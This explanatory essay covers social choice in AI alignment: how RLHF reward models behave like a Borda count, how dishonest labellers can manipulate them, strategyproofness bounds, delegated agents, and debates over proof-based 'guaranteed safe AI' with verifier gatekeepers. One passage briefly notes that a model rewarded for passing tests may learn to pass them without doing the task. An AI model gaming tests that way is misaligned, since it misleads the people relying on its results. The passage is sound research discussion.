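The kidney study turned thousands of choices between imaginary patients into one score for each kind of patient. Developers of AI chatbots do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers, often paid workers, read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score called a reward, to match the labellers' choices as closely as possible. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards.

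Labellers disagree, but training on their preferences produces one policy, a single way of choosing answers, that serves everybody. A labeller who wants the chatbot to behave differently has to change it for everyone, much as a voter does in an election, whereas a school district can send two children to different schools.

### The Borda count in the reward model

The usual reward model assumes that a labeller prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

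$$\sigma(r_y-r_{y'})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_{y'})}},$$

where $r_y$ is the reward of $y$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and with $p=e^r$ it is the same formula that the kidney study used.

Training an AI on the choices of people who disagree can give the same ranking as a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose three labellers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2 × 1 = 2. B wins, although three of the five labellers prefer A to both B and C.

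The reward model also puts B first. Let $s_{yy'}$ be the share of labellers who prefer $y$ to $y'$. If labellers compare every pair equally often and the model can give each answer any reward, the best fit satisfies, for every answer $y$,

$$\sum_{y'\neq y}\sigma(r_y-r_{y'})=\sum_{y'\neq y}s_{yy'}.$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$ divided by the number of labellers. The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher rewards, so the rewards must rank the answers by their Borda counts. In the example, the fitted model predicts that people will choose B over A 58 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of the labellers prefer B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) includes a proof, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces the result to papers from 2009 and 2024.

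Voters can manipulate a Borda count by ranking a strong rival to their favourite lower than they really would. If one of the three labellers who favour A falsely ranks C above B, A and B tie on 6 points. If two do, A wins.

Real reward models can't set each answer's reward independently, because the same parameters score all the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are a weighted sum of an answer's features. With such rewards, standard fitting can rank answer B above answer A even when every voter prefers A, which a Borda count never does. RLHF does better under other assumptions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF follows the majority on each pair of answers if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

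### One labeller against nine

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how much damage one dishonest labeller could do. In their model, each of $k$ labellers has a private weight for every feature of an answer and values the answer at the weighted sum of its features. Everybody labels a fixed set of pairs of answers, following the Bradley–Terry formula, but a dishonest labeller labels as if their weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value to the labellers.

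One existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each labeller's weights separately and looks for the policy with the highest total value. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single labeller can ruin it. With numbers filled in, their example has two possible answers:

| | Accuracy | Promotion of a cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer b | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

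Nine labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1/9 each. The tenth cares only about the cause, with a weight of 1, the largest that the model allows. Nobody cares about length. If everybody is honest, answer a has a total value of 0.99 and answer b has 0.1, so the policy gives answer a. If the tenth labeller instead pretends to care only about length, with a weight of 1, answer b appears to be worth 0.995 and wins. The tenth labeller gains 0.1, while the true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1. If answer b promotes the cause even less, almost all of the value disappears.

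Labellers never state their weights, so they can lie about them only through the labels they give. In the Bradley–Terry model, people who care more choose more consistently. The nine honest labellers care so little that each would pick the accurate answer only 53 per cent of the time, while a labeller with a weight of 1 on length would pick the long answer 73 per cent of the time. So the example works only if nine people are close to indifferent and a tenth pretends to care a great deal.

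### The 1/k bound

A developer could look for a strategyproof method, which leaves labellers nothing to gain from lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for every such method, there is some group of $k$ labellers for whom it achieves at most about $1/k$ of the best possible total value. With ten labellers that is about one-tenth, and collecting more labels does not help.

The proof turns the training method into a voting rule.

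1. Take any election with $k$ voters and treat each candidate as a possible answer with a feature of its own. Labellers can then rank the answers in any order.
2. Let each labeller value their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing.
3. Train a policy on these labellers and elect whichever answer it gives. If nobody can gain by lying to the training method, nobody can gain by lying in the election.

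The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, says that if three or more candidates can win, a strategyproof voting rule without randomness must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite. An and Du point out that the theorem covers learned voting rules as well as written ones. A strategyproof training method without randomness must therefore either obey one labeller or always choose between the same two answers.

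The method can do badly in both cases. If it obeys one labeller, that labeller's favourite answer may be worth almost nothing to the others, who may all favour that labeller's second choice. The method then achieves a total value of about 1, when about $k$ was possible. If it can only ever give two answers, everybody may agree that two other answers are best, and the method then achieves almost nothing.

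Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to policies that choose at random, using a later theorem by Gibbard about lotteries. In their example, the labellers all have different favourites but share a second choice, which is worth nearly $k$ in total. Drawing a labeller at random and giving their favourite never produces the shared answer. But this part of the proof overlooks rules such as tossing a coin between one labeller's top two answers, which is also strategyproof and would produce the shared answer half the time. An example with many nearly equal favourites ahead of the shared answer seems to fix this.

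The bound is on the worst-case loss from a strategyproof method, not the usual loss. If ten labellers want the same answer, even a dictatorship gives it to all of them. The loss reaches nine-tenths only if the method picks an answer that one labeller wants and nobody else values, when another answer would have pleased almost everyone. The proof also assumes that labellers can rank the answers in any order. If the possible preferences or policies are more limited, a strategyproof method may do much better.

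### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method for one such limited setting. It estimates each labeller's weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight across labellers for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

Suppose you want more of some feature. If its median weight is positive, the policy already provides as much of it as possible. If the median is negative, exaggerating your preference can't raise the median, just as exaggerating how far away you live couldn't move a clinic built at the median address.

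This argument requires that the policy can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others, so that the possible combinations of averages form a box, or hyperrectangle. But features often conflict. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very thorough. The argument can fail even with two features and only two possible answers, such as when answer a has 0.5 of each feature, while b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second.

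| | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Labeller 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Labeller 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, a scores 0.45 and b scores 0.375, so the policy gives a. Labeller 1 slightly prefers b, valuing it at 0.75 and a at 0.7. If labeller 1 claims not to care about the second feature, that feature's median weight drops to 0 and b wins by 0.375 to 0.25. The elections in the proof of the $1/k$ bound break the same requirement, because electing one candidate means giving up all the others.

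When the requirement holds, labeller $i$ can gain at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by lying, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller. The number $\kappa_i$ is large if the labeller's comparisons reveal little about some policy that the method might choose. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. If labellers could state their weights directly, lying would gain them nothing. The remaining incentive comes from estimation errors, which can make a weak liking look like a dislike, so a labeller may exaggerate to be safe.

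Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the best possible policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. Their bound on the loss includes a term proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$, which shrinks to zero only if the comparisons per labeller grow faster than the square of the number of labellers. A more serious problem is that they treat the median weight as close to the average when there are many labellers, which is not true if opinion is lopsided. Suppose 40 per cent of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 60 per cent give it −0.1. The average is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, no matter how many labellers there are. The policy would then minimise a feature that it should maximise. The claim therefore needs a further assumption, such as that weights are spread symmetrically around their average.

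### When labellers are decisive

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF, which pools everybody's labels without recording who gave them. They consider questions with two possible answers each, and people who value answers by weighted features, as before. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in features between the two answers to question $z$, $q_z$ how often the question comes up, and $\mu_z$ the share of labels that favour the first answer. The trained model has weights $\hat\theta$ and gives the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\hat\theta)$. The best fit satisfies

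$$\sum_z q_z\,\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\hat\theta)\,\alpha_z=\sum_z q_z\,\mu_z\,\alpha_z.$$

A person with weights $\theta_n$ values the first answer to question $z$ more than the second by $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n$. Multiplying both sides of the equation by $\theta_n$ therefore compares what that person gets when the trained model answers the questions (left) with what they get when a randomly chosen labeller answers each one (right). The two sides are equal, so on average everybody does exactly as well under the trained model as under random labellers. This assumes that the same questions come up in use as in training, and equally often.

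Decisive labellers always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. With such labellers, RLHF amounts to a separate vote on each question, in which an answer that gets 70 per cent of the votes counts as if the model gave it 70 per cent of the time. A labeller who votes falsely can only increase the share of the answer they like less, so RLHF is strategyproof in this limit.

Labellers who are not decisive can gain by exaggerating. A labeller with a slight preference might honestly choose the preferred answer 60 per cent of the time. If one labeller in ten chose it every time instead, its share of all labels would rise by 4 percentage points. More exaggeration always helps a little more, so no amount of it is optimal. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the gap between RLHF and the strategyproof vote shrinks exponentially as labellers become more decisive.

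### How the two results fit together

The ten labellers from the earlier example show why the two papers seem to disagree. If all ten are decisive and the developer uses ordinary RLHF, nine vote for answer a and one votes for answer b. The model then gives answer a 90 per cent of the time, for an average total value of 0.90 out of a possible 0.99. The tenth labeller already votes for b, so lying would not help. Even if the others are not decisive, one labeller in ten can change the share of labels on any question by at most 10 percentage points. The other method led to disaster because it estimated how strongly each person felt and added up the results, which let one person outweigh nine.

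The vote on each question doesn't contradict the $1/k$ bound either. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to it because each question has only two answers, but the vote can still lose most of the possible value. If nine people each prefer answer X by 1 and one person prefers Y by 10, Y is better in total, yet the model gives X 90 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a randomly chosen person can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The median has the same weakness. Both methods give people less reason to exaggerate because they give little or no weight to how much people care, although that is sometimes the most important consideration.

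The favourable result also depends on how the developer uses the reward model. It applies to a chatbot that chooses between two answers in proportion to their fitted probabilities. A chatbot that always gives the highest-reward answer would give B in the example of A, B and C, and A's supporters could change this by lying, even though all five labellers are decisive. Developers usually train the chatbot to earn high rewards but limit how far this training can change it, so real systems fall between these two cases.

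Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their ideas on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Following a random person's preferences lost only a limited share of the possible welfare, because the extreme conflicts in the proof did not occur. Some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers still did worse than they would have with random answers, whether the method was RLHF, the strategyproof rule or maximising total welfare.

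One remedy is to maximise total welfare subject to a limit on how much anybody can lose, which in effect gives extra weight to people who would otherwise lose more than the limit allows. In the tests this protected those people but lowered average welfare. The limits depend on reported preferences, however, so people might exaggerate how much a policy harms them. The calculations also reduced each chatbot answer to 15 features, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that 15 are enough.

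It is unclear how often labellers would lie to steer a chatbot. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk misstate their background or experience to get better-paid tasks, but these workers lie for money, not to influence a model. Hao and Duan's own method gives more weight to workers who turn out to be right, and they prove that this makes honesty the best strategy. The method applies to questions whose answers the developer can check later, such as whether a road was congested, but not to questions of taste.

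### Telling an AI agent what you want

People also state their preferences when they instruct an AI agent to act for them. The agents in the school-choice experiment received finished preference lists. Dube (2026) studies the step before that in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, and works out when people benefit from describing themselves honestly to their own agents.

Let $\pi(t)$ be the action that the agent takes when you give it the description $t$, and let $u$ be the value you can expect from an action. Your true description is $\theta$. The agent's reachable actions, $R$, are those that some description would lead it to take. Then

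$$\max_t u(\pi(t))-u(\pi(\theta))=\max_{m\in R}u(m)-u(\pi(\theta)).$$

The left-hand side is the most you can gain by misdescribing yourself. The right-hand side is the agent's shortfall, which is how much better its best reachable action would be for you than the one it takes when you are honest. They are equal because the reachable actions are defined as the ones you can get by choosing a description. Honesty is therefore your best strategy exactly when the agent responds to it with the reachable action that is best for you. This result is close to Hammond's theorem about menus, with $R$ as the menu, and Dube presents it as a generalisation of earlier work by Kolumbus and Nisan.

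Constraints on the agent can create such a shortfall. Suppose an agent bids for you in an auction in which the winner pays their own bid. The item is worth 200 to you, and the only rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 300. The best bid is 100, with an expected profit of 33.3. Now suppose a rule reduces the part of any bid above 40 to 40 per cent of its size. If you report your true value, the agent chooses 100, the rule reduces it to 64, and your expected profit is 29.0. If you claim that the item is worth 380, the agent chooses 190, the rule reduces it to 100, and your expected profit is again 33.3.

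Dube proves that no constraint of this kind can have all three of these properties:

- It is binding, so that an honest description no longer leads to your best action.
- It is truthful, so that you can't gain by misdescribing yourself.
- It preserves capability, so that some description still leads to your best action.

The proof assumes that there is a single best action. If an honest description doesn't lead to that action but another description does, you gain by giving the other one. A strict limit of 40 on bids would remove this incentive, but it would also make the agent less capable. The agent would bid 40, and your expected profit would be 21.3, which no description could raise.

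In Dube's tests, 25 language models from five companies bid under the softer rule without knowing about it. Clients of every model could gain by misdescribing their values to it. Because Dube had imposed the rule and 17 of the models made exactly the bids that theory recommends, the gain for those models' clients follows from arithmetic. In a second, more informative test, Dube offered five models a list of allowed bids, and four picked the best one for an honest client, which removed any reason to lie. When the models received the formula for the rule instead of the list, only two corrected for it well, and the other three overcorrected.

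The identity and the three-way conflict are theorems about agents that respond to descriptions in a fixed way. Dube also suggests that a chatbot's safety training is a constraint of this kind and that jailbreaking, which means using cleverly worded prompts to get around that training, is a form of misdescription. Dube acknowledges that this is an interpretation. The tests did not cover any model's own safety training, and the theorem doesn't show how easily a user could find a false description that works.

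"Capability" here also includes the ability to give users what they want, which a developer may want to limit. If a user wants help with a weapon, the constraint is meant to reduce capability. In that case, the theorem is a reason to ensure that no prompt can produce the dangerous answer, rather than rely on a filter that blocks it only when users are honest about why they want it.

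## Arguments for and against requiring proof

The argument for preferring a proved rule to a learned policy has four premises:

1. Somebody can state the desired property exactly.
2. The property captures what people care about.
3. The proof's assumptions hold when the rule is in use.
4. The assurance is worth what the rule gives up in performance.

The argument looks good for New York's school places. Strategyproofness takes one line of algebra to state, and according to the city's own lists, few children missed out on a school they would have preferred because of it. The argument is much harder to make for AI systems in general, and people who work on AI safety disagree about all four premises.

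### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of highly capable AI systems should give quantitative safety guarantees, much as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. In the proposed design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that the AI violates it. The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier has approved them.

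Each part can be weaker or stronger. In the weakest world models, the assumptions are implicit in the AI's training data. A causal model that human experts have fully checked is much better. In the strongest case, the specification holds in every possible world, so the proof needs no world model. Strategyproofness comes close to this because it holds whatever the other participants report. Verifiers range from informal tests, through automated searches for failures (like the searches for profitable lies in auctions), to proofs short enough for a person to read.

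Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone is too weak for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A long clean record is reliable evidence of safety only if conditions stay the same. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without an accident, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to seeing them.

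### Can anyone state the right property?

One of the paper's examples is an AI that would check orders for synthetic DNA and verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that nobody can define or predict harm well enough for this. He thinks predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require a physical simulation of the whole body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He thinks misinformation is no easier to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

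Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered critics in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). He proposes proving a narrower property, that the synthesis machine makes only sequences a biosafety board has listed as permitted. He adds that "we certainly weren't proposing" an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. He was discussing an earlier paper of his, but the 2024 paper does include such a judge, and Dickson's objection to it seems right. The list answers that objection well, but researchers could not make a useful new sequence until the board had approved it, so the property that is easier to state reduces performance more.

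A property can also be exact and still miss much of what matters, as the British liver score does with its five-year limit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that outsiders can inspect and dispute a written one. AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different answers. This reply is fair, but it mainly supports writing objectives down, which a developer can do without proving anything about them.

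### Proofs about models of the world

Dickson mainly objects that a proof covers symbols and not the physical world. Before the *Perseverance* rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that certain internal bugs would not make its landing software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, perfect software would remove only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

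Ammann replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. It might say only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, and the system is safe at every temperature below 50, the guarantee holds although nobody can predict the actual temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues also want guarantees to reflect the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose this chance is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for $n$ steps. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least

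$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the chance of failure at each step, $\varepsilon$, is 0.001, the chance of staying safe is 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. Ammann therefore suggests proving safety over short periods, with a simple backup controller ready to take over. The proof then only needs to show that the backup could still recover the situation.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part design only moves the problem, because developers still have to convince everybody that the world model matches the world. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. He also complains that advocates discuss simple, closed systems when they argue that proof is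 feasible, but current AI when they argue that it is necessary.

The disagreement is sharpest over how to model people. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that an AI's unforeseen effects reach the social world as much as the physical one, so a world model has to include both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing each person a set of possible behaviours and checking that the system is safe for all of them. Strategyproofness does this for the reports people give to a mechanism. The approach works less well for a chatbot that might manipulate its users. Almost no chatbot will pass if the set includes a user who believes anything, but leaving that user out means the proof does not cover the people most at risk.

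Allocation rules mostly avoid this difficulty because their theorems are about reports and placements, which the authority has on file. A theorem about whether a refugee will find work would need a model of employers.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research priorities but notes that the world models are still hard to build. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a programme on guaranteed safety that Dalrymple designed. In 2024 the programme aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that by May 2026 early international agreement had become less likely, and the programme had turned to verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Dickson also expects formal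 verification to do the most good in software. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified software running on real machines, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack.

### Why attackers change the odds

Suppose a learned policy has an exploitable flaw in one case out of 10,000. A test on 1,000 random cases has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A participant who has a copy of the policy and tries a million cases will almost certainly find it and can then exploit it repeatedly, so the average failure rate of 0.01 per cent holds only when participants aren't looking for failures.

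Omohundro expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every weakness in software and machines that nobody has proved safe. A similar problem can arise in training, where a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without doing the intended task. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because the model must show that its code is correct in all cases.

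If a proof is correct, an attacker can only target its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Similarly, an applicant who can't gain from a false ranking under DA may still gain from a false address. The proof still helps officials because they know which assumptions to guard and can, for example, ask for proof of address. With an unproved policy, they may not learn of a weakness until somebody exploits it. A proof also makes the specification more important, since a strong optimiser will find whatever the specification fails to forbid.

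The need for proof therefore depends on who could search for failures and what they would gain. Refugees in the Swiss trial had little chance to influence the facts about them. The important question was whether more of them found work, and an average from a randomised trial was the right kind of evidence to answer it.

### How much performance to give up

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If developers accepted only verified software, they would fall behind competitors who didn't. Omohundro replies that developers could keep using neural networks. A network could run any computation, provided that it supplied a proof with each answer, and a gatekeeper could check the proof with little computation. This suits problems such as writing code, where a proof of correctness is possible. It doesn't help with predictions,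 such as whether a particular person will find a job in Groningen, because nobody can prove them.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use predictive models simple enough to understand, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Such explanations can misdescribe what the black box does, and in her view a simple model often predicts just as well.

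*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) provides some evidence on how much accuracy is lost by using a simple model. The study used records of about 275,000 German jobseekers to predict who would be out of work longest. A decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on one sheet of paper, found 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the people most in need than a much more complex model. An employment office could make up the difference by interviewing more people. The tree comes with no theorem about its accuracy, so this result supports readable rules more than proved ones.

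The loss from requiring a proved property varies even more. It was tiny in the certified single-item auctions, but the $1/k$ bound shows that it can be very large when many people train an AI. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but it can't reduce a loss that follows from the property itself. Whether the assurance is worth the loss therefore depends on the application.

### Hand-written rules have objectives too

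Supporters of learning can reply that hand-written rules also have objectives, which often go unexamined. DA carries out a city's priorities exactly. If children who live within walking distance come first, and homes near good schools are expensive, DA favours richer families even though every theorem about it still holds. A fixed rule also can't use facts its designers left out, while a learned policy can adjust to many details of a case. An and Du add that requiring a guarantee for every conceivable case can rule out mechanisms that would do well in the cases that arise, and that classical proofs often assume people behave more rationally than they do.

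In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case against predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example. They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of common flaws. For example, accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, and the recorded outcome may be a poor measure of what matters, as when arrests are used to measure crime. People may also change their behaviour to influence their scores, and a proper right of appeal may use up the savings that made the system attractive. In a blog post, *AI cannot predict the future*, the group turns its criticisms into 27 questions that campaigners and developers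 can ask about a system.

GeoMatch is predictive optimisation by this definition, and its developers have answered part of the challenge. The Swiss trial measured employment rather than the accuracy of predictions, so it tested whether the decisions were better, but it did not give refugees a way to contest them.

The critics are right to put the burden of proof on developers, but it is less clear why hand-written rules should be exempt. People chose the Boston mechanism and the liver score's five-year limit, and officials should have to justify such choices just as developers should. They should also have to compare any new system with the one it would replace.

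### Better predictions or more places?

Even an accurate prediction may be a poor use of money. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares two ways to improve a programme such as tutoring, which are to predict better who will benefit and to help more people. Let $\alpha$ be the share of people the programme can help, and $\gamma^2$ the share of the variation in benefits that the predictions explain. In a simple model with normally distributed benefits, expanding access is worth roughly

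$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}$$

times as much as an equally small improvement in $\gamma$. If the predictions explain 4 per cent of the variation and the programme can help 1 per cent of people, the ratio is 0.2/0.01 = 20. Expanding access is then the better investment unless it costs more than 20 times as much.

The German data show a similar pattern. About 15 per cent of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. With the complex model, an office that could interview 10 per cent of jobseekers would reach 28 per cent of these cases, and one that could interview 25 per cent would reach 56 per cent. At the lower capacity, even perfect predictions could not raise the figure above 67 per cent, because the office could not interview enough people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that small improvements in prediction help most when the existing predictions are almost useless or almost perfect,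 but most public programmes fall in between.

These results strengthen the case for simple rules, because an authority can often compensate for weaker predictions by serving more people. But Perdomo limits the claim to programmes that benefit most recipients, whose costs are known, and where the statistical model is sound. The claim also assumes that money can buy more of whatever the programme allocates, and the NHS can't simply buy more livers. In refugee placement, every family gets a place, but some places suit a family better than others, so extra capacity helps only if it is in the right town.

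The evidence on targeting individuals is also mixed. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites a finding that early-warning systems in Wisconsin schools could deliver much of their value without predicting each pupil's risk. But in *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), visiting the properties with the highest predicted risk prevented more evictions than untargeted methods did. Targeting did better even in a highly segregated area, although an earlier theoretical model had favoured untargeted help where inequality between areas was high.

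### Decisions that people can challenge

People affected by a correct decision may still see it as illegitimate if they can't understand, predict or appeal it. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes that advice to a decision-maker is legitimate if its justification convinces that person and whoever provides it has actively looked for objections. COMPAS fails this standard because its score rests on hidden assumptions that its users can't question.

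A proof is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy. MenuNet provably rewards honest lists, but a family can't learn from it why a particular school was closed to their child. The German decision tree has no such proof, yet a jobseeker could follow its steps and point out a wrong answer about their work history. People need something definite to dispute when they appeal. If a learned policy used a wrong fact, they can ask for a correction, but it is hard to argue that a fact should have counted for less when nobody can say how much it counted.

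Some proved properties give families a reason for the outcome. Because deferred acceptance is stable, a district can tell any family whose child was turned away from a school that the school filled its seats with children who had higher priority. The family can check this if the district publishes the lowest priority among the children admitted. Top trading cycles is efficient but provides no comparable reason.

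Strategyproofness also lets officials publish the whole rule without showing anyone how to gain from a false ranking. Under the Boston mechanism, explaining the rule more clearly showed people how to exploit it. Operators of manipulable systems therefore have a reason to keep the details secret, which makes it harder to appeal.

But people need to know that the published rule is the one in use. Dickson points out that someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether a proof about "the system" refers to the one answering. Ammann's programme now treats this as an open research problem, along with the question of who should decide which risks a specification allows. Inspections and independent reruns could confirm which rule a school match used, because the inputs are lists and the rule is short. For a large AI system, outsiders would need access to its code and hardware,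 and Dickson doubts that AI companies would grant it.
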